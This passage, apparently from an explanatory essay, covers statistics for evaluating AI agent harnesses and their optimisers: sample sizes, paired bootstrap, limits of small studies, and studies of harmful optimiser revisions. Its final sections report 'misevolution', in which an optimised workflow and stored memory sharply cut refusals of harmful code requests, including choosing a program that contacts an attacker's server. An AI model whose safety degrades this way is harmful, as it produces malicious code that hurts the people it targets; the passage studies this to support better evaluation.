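Let q again be the share of problems on which one system succeeds and the other fails, and let g be the true gain in success rate. If both systems answer the same problems, the number needed is about

n = (1.96 × √q + 0.84 × √(q − g²))² / g²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good systems would appear different in about one study in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the study would detect a true gain of size g four times out of five.

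Suppose the systems disagree on 20% of problems and the new one is 10 points better. It then wins on 15% of problems and loses on 5%. The formula gives

n = (1.96 × √0.20 + 0.84 × √0.19)² / 0.01 ≈ 155

In a typical study of that size, the new system would win on about 23 problems and lose on eight. Halving the gain to 5 points roughly quadruples the number of problems needed, to 625.

| Share of problems with different results | 20-point gain | 10-point gain | 5-point gain |
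|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37 | 155 | 625 |
| 30% | 56 | 233 | 940 |
| 40% | 76 | 312 | 1,250 |

Testing both systems on the same problems saves a lot of labels. If each system had its own set, detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% would take about 387 problems per system, or 774 in total.

Repeated runs can further reduce the number of labelled problems needed. Suppose half the variance in the difference between the systems comes from randomness between runs and half from differences between problems. Running each system three times on each problem cuts the first half to a third, so the number of problems falls from 155 to about 103. Even unlimited runs could not reduce it below about 78. If an expert needs half an hour to label a problem, three runs would save about 26 hours of labelling.

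The analysis should first average each system's results over repeated runs of the same problem, because repeated runs do not add problems to the sample. A paired bootstrap, which Ding and colleagues also use, can then estimate how much the average difference between the systems would vary with other problems of the same kind. It draws thousands of new samples from the original problems, allowing repeats and keeping both systems' results for each problem together, and recalculates the average difference for each sample.

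The number of problems should stay fixed once the study starts. Someone who keeps adding problems until the difference between two systems is significant will get a significant result far more than 5% of the time even when the systems are equally good, unless the test accounts for repeated looks at the data.

### What 30 problems can show

With 30 problems and 20% disagreement, the systems will differ on about six. If the new system wins all six, an exact test gives a 3% probability that two equally good systems would produce a result at least this one-sided. If it wins five and loses one, the probability is 22%, even though its measured lead is 13 percentage points.

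A study of this size would detect a true 10-point gain only about one time in ten. If the measured difference is zero, the 95% interval extends about 16 points either way. The study therefore can't establish that a loop is slightly better than repeated sampling, or that the two are equally good.

Thirty problems are enough to find a large difference or a frequent fault. If a loop returns an unusable answer on 10% of problems, there is a 96% chance of seeing this at least once in thirty. A small study also gives a good estimate of cost and a rough estimate of how often the systems disagree, which helps in planning a larger study.

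A small evaluation can also support a decision without proving which system is more accurate. If the critique-and-refinement loop costs 20 times as much as a single agent, and each solves two problems that the other misses, the single agent is usually the sensible choice. The loop might still be 10 percentage points more accurate, but anyone who wants to pay for it should first collect evidence of that.

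### Judging the optimiser's steps

When there are too few labels to measure the final gain precisely, evaluators can also examine individual revisions. In *Towards Direct Evaluation of Harness Optimizers via Priority Ranking* (2026), people inspected 150 harnesses from searches with three different models as the optimiser, or meta-agent, and judged 44.8% to 48.2% of the revisions harmful. One harmful revision instructed a customer service agent to skip the greeting and start with a text-matching tool, which led to 14 pointless tool calls and failed tasks.

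Most of these mistakes remained in the final harness. About 18% of the mistakes in prompts had disappeared, compared with under 6% of those in tools, memory and workflows. The optimisers were also poor at predicting whether their own revisions would help, with average accuracies from 33% to 55%.

These figures rest on only one person's judgement in each domain, and some revisions were counted as errors for being redundant or too specific, even if they did no measurable harm. Each round also tested the harness on only four tasks. If those scores determined whether a revision had helped, many of the outcomes the optimisers had to predict were due to luck.

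The paper then introduces a test that doesn't require a full search. The optimiser reads a harness's history and ranks four components (prompt, tools, memory and workflow) by how much the agent would gain from changing each. To find the right order, the researchers had three coding agents revise each component and measured the effect. They kept 182 cases where these results agreed well enough. The best optimiser put the right component first 30.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

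Across 12 optimisers, this accuracy correlated at 0.60 with the gains from real searches. The 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.87, so the ranking test is promising for screening optimisers but does not predict their gains precisely. The test cost about $64 instead of $524 and took about an hour instead of 18. None of the experiments involved multi-agent systems, where a fault in one agent may appear in another agent's output.

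A further experiment suggests that diagnosis is the harder part of repairing a harness. Three optimisers repaired 5% to 18% of faulty harnesses on their own, but 35% to 56% when the researchers told them which component was at fault. For a loop like MAS-ZERO, a person without an answer key could check whether each critique in a sample identifies a real fault and whether the next design fixes it. This can reveal a critic that misreads the records, but it can't show that the final answers are better.

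### Properties that nobody scored

A search can also damage something its score doesn't measure. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call such harmful changes "misevolution". They ran AFlow for 20 rounds on HumanEval's ordinary programming problems, using Qwen2.5-72B. Then they tested the initial and final workflows on requests for harmful code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark.

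| Response to harmful requests (%) | Refused | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Initial workflow | 36.3 | 54.4 |
| Workflow after 20 rounds | 5.6 | 83.1 |
| The same, with a safety instruction | 13.1 | 77.5 |

The final workflow, which looks harmless, generates three solutions independently and has an ensemble step choose one. Shao and colleagues found that this step tended to choose the more detailed solution, which could also be the more dangerous one. In one case, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages to simulate this. Adding the safety instruction to the ensemble step restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals.

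Choosing among several attempts could explain much of the drop in refusals. If each of three attempts refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, all three refuse in 0.363³ = 4.8% of cases. A step that always prefers an answer to a refusal would therefore lower the refusal rate to 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. Independence is a strong assumption, however, because a model tends to refuse the same requests each time. The experiment also covers only one search with one model and has no hand-made version of the same ensemble for comparison. Still, any system that picks the most complete of several answers could have this problem, including a repeated-sampling baseline.

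Memory can have a similar effect. A coding agent's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it stored lessons from three rounds of software repairs. Telling the agent to treat the lessons only as references raised the rate to 66.9%.

An evaluation should therefore include properties that the critic never judged, such as refusals, the handling of private data and actions outside the task. Refusal tests take fairly little work because they don't require solved problems, only someone to judge whether the system complied. The same requests should go to the initial system, the final one and the main baseline.

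Thirty requests would usually be enough to detect a drop as large as the one Shao and colleagues measured. But they can't show that a system is safe, because even if it complies with none of them, its true rate of compliance could still be almost 10%. Detecting a rare but serious failure takes a much larger test.
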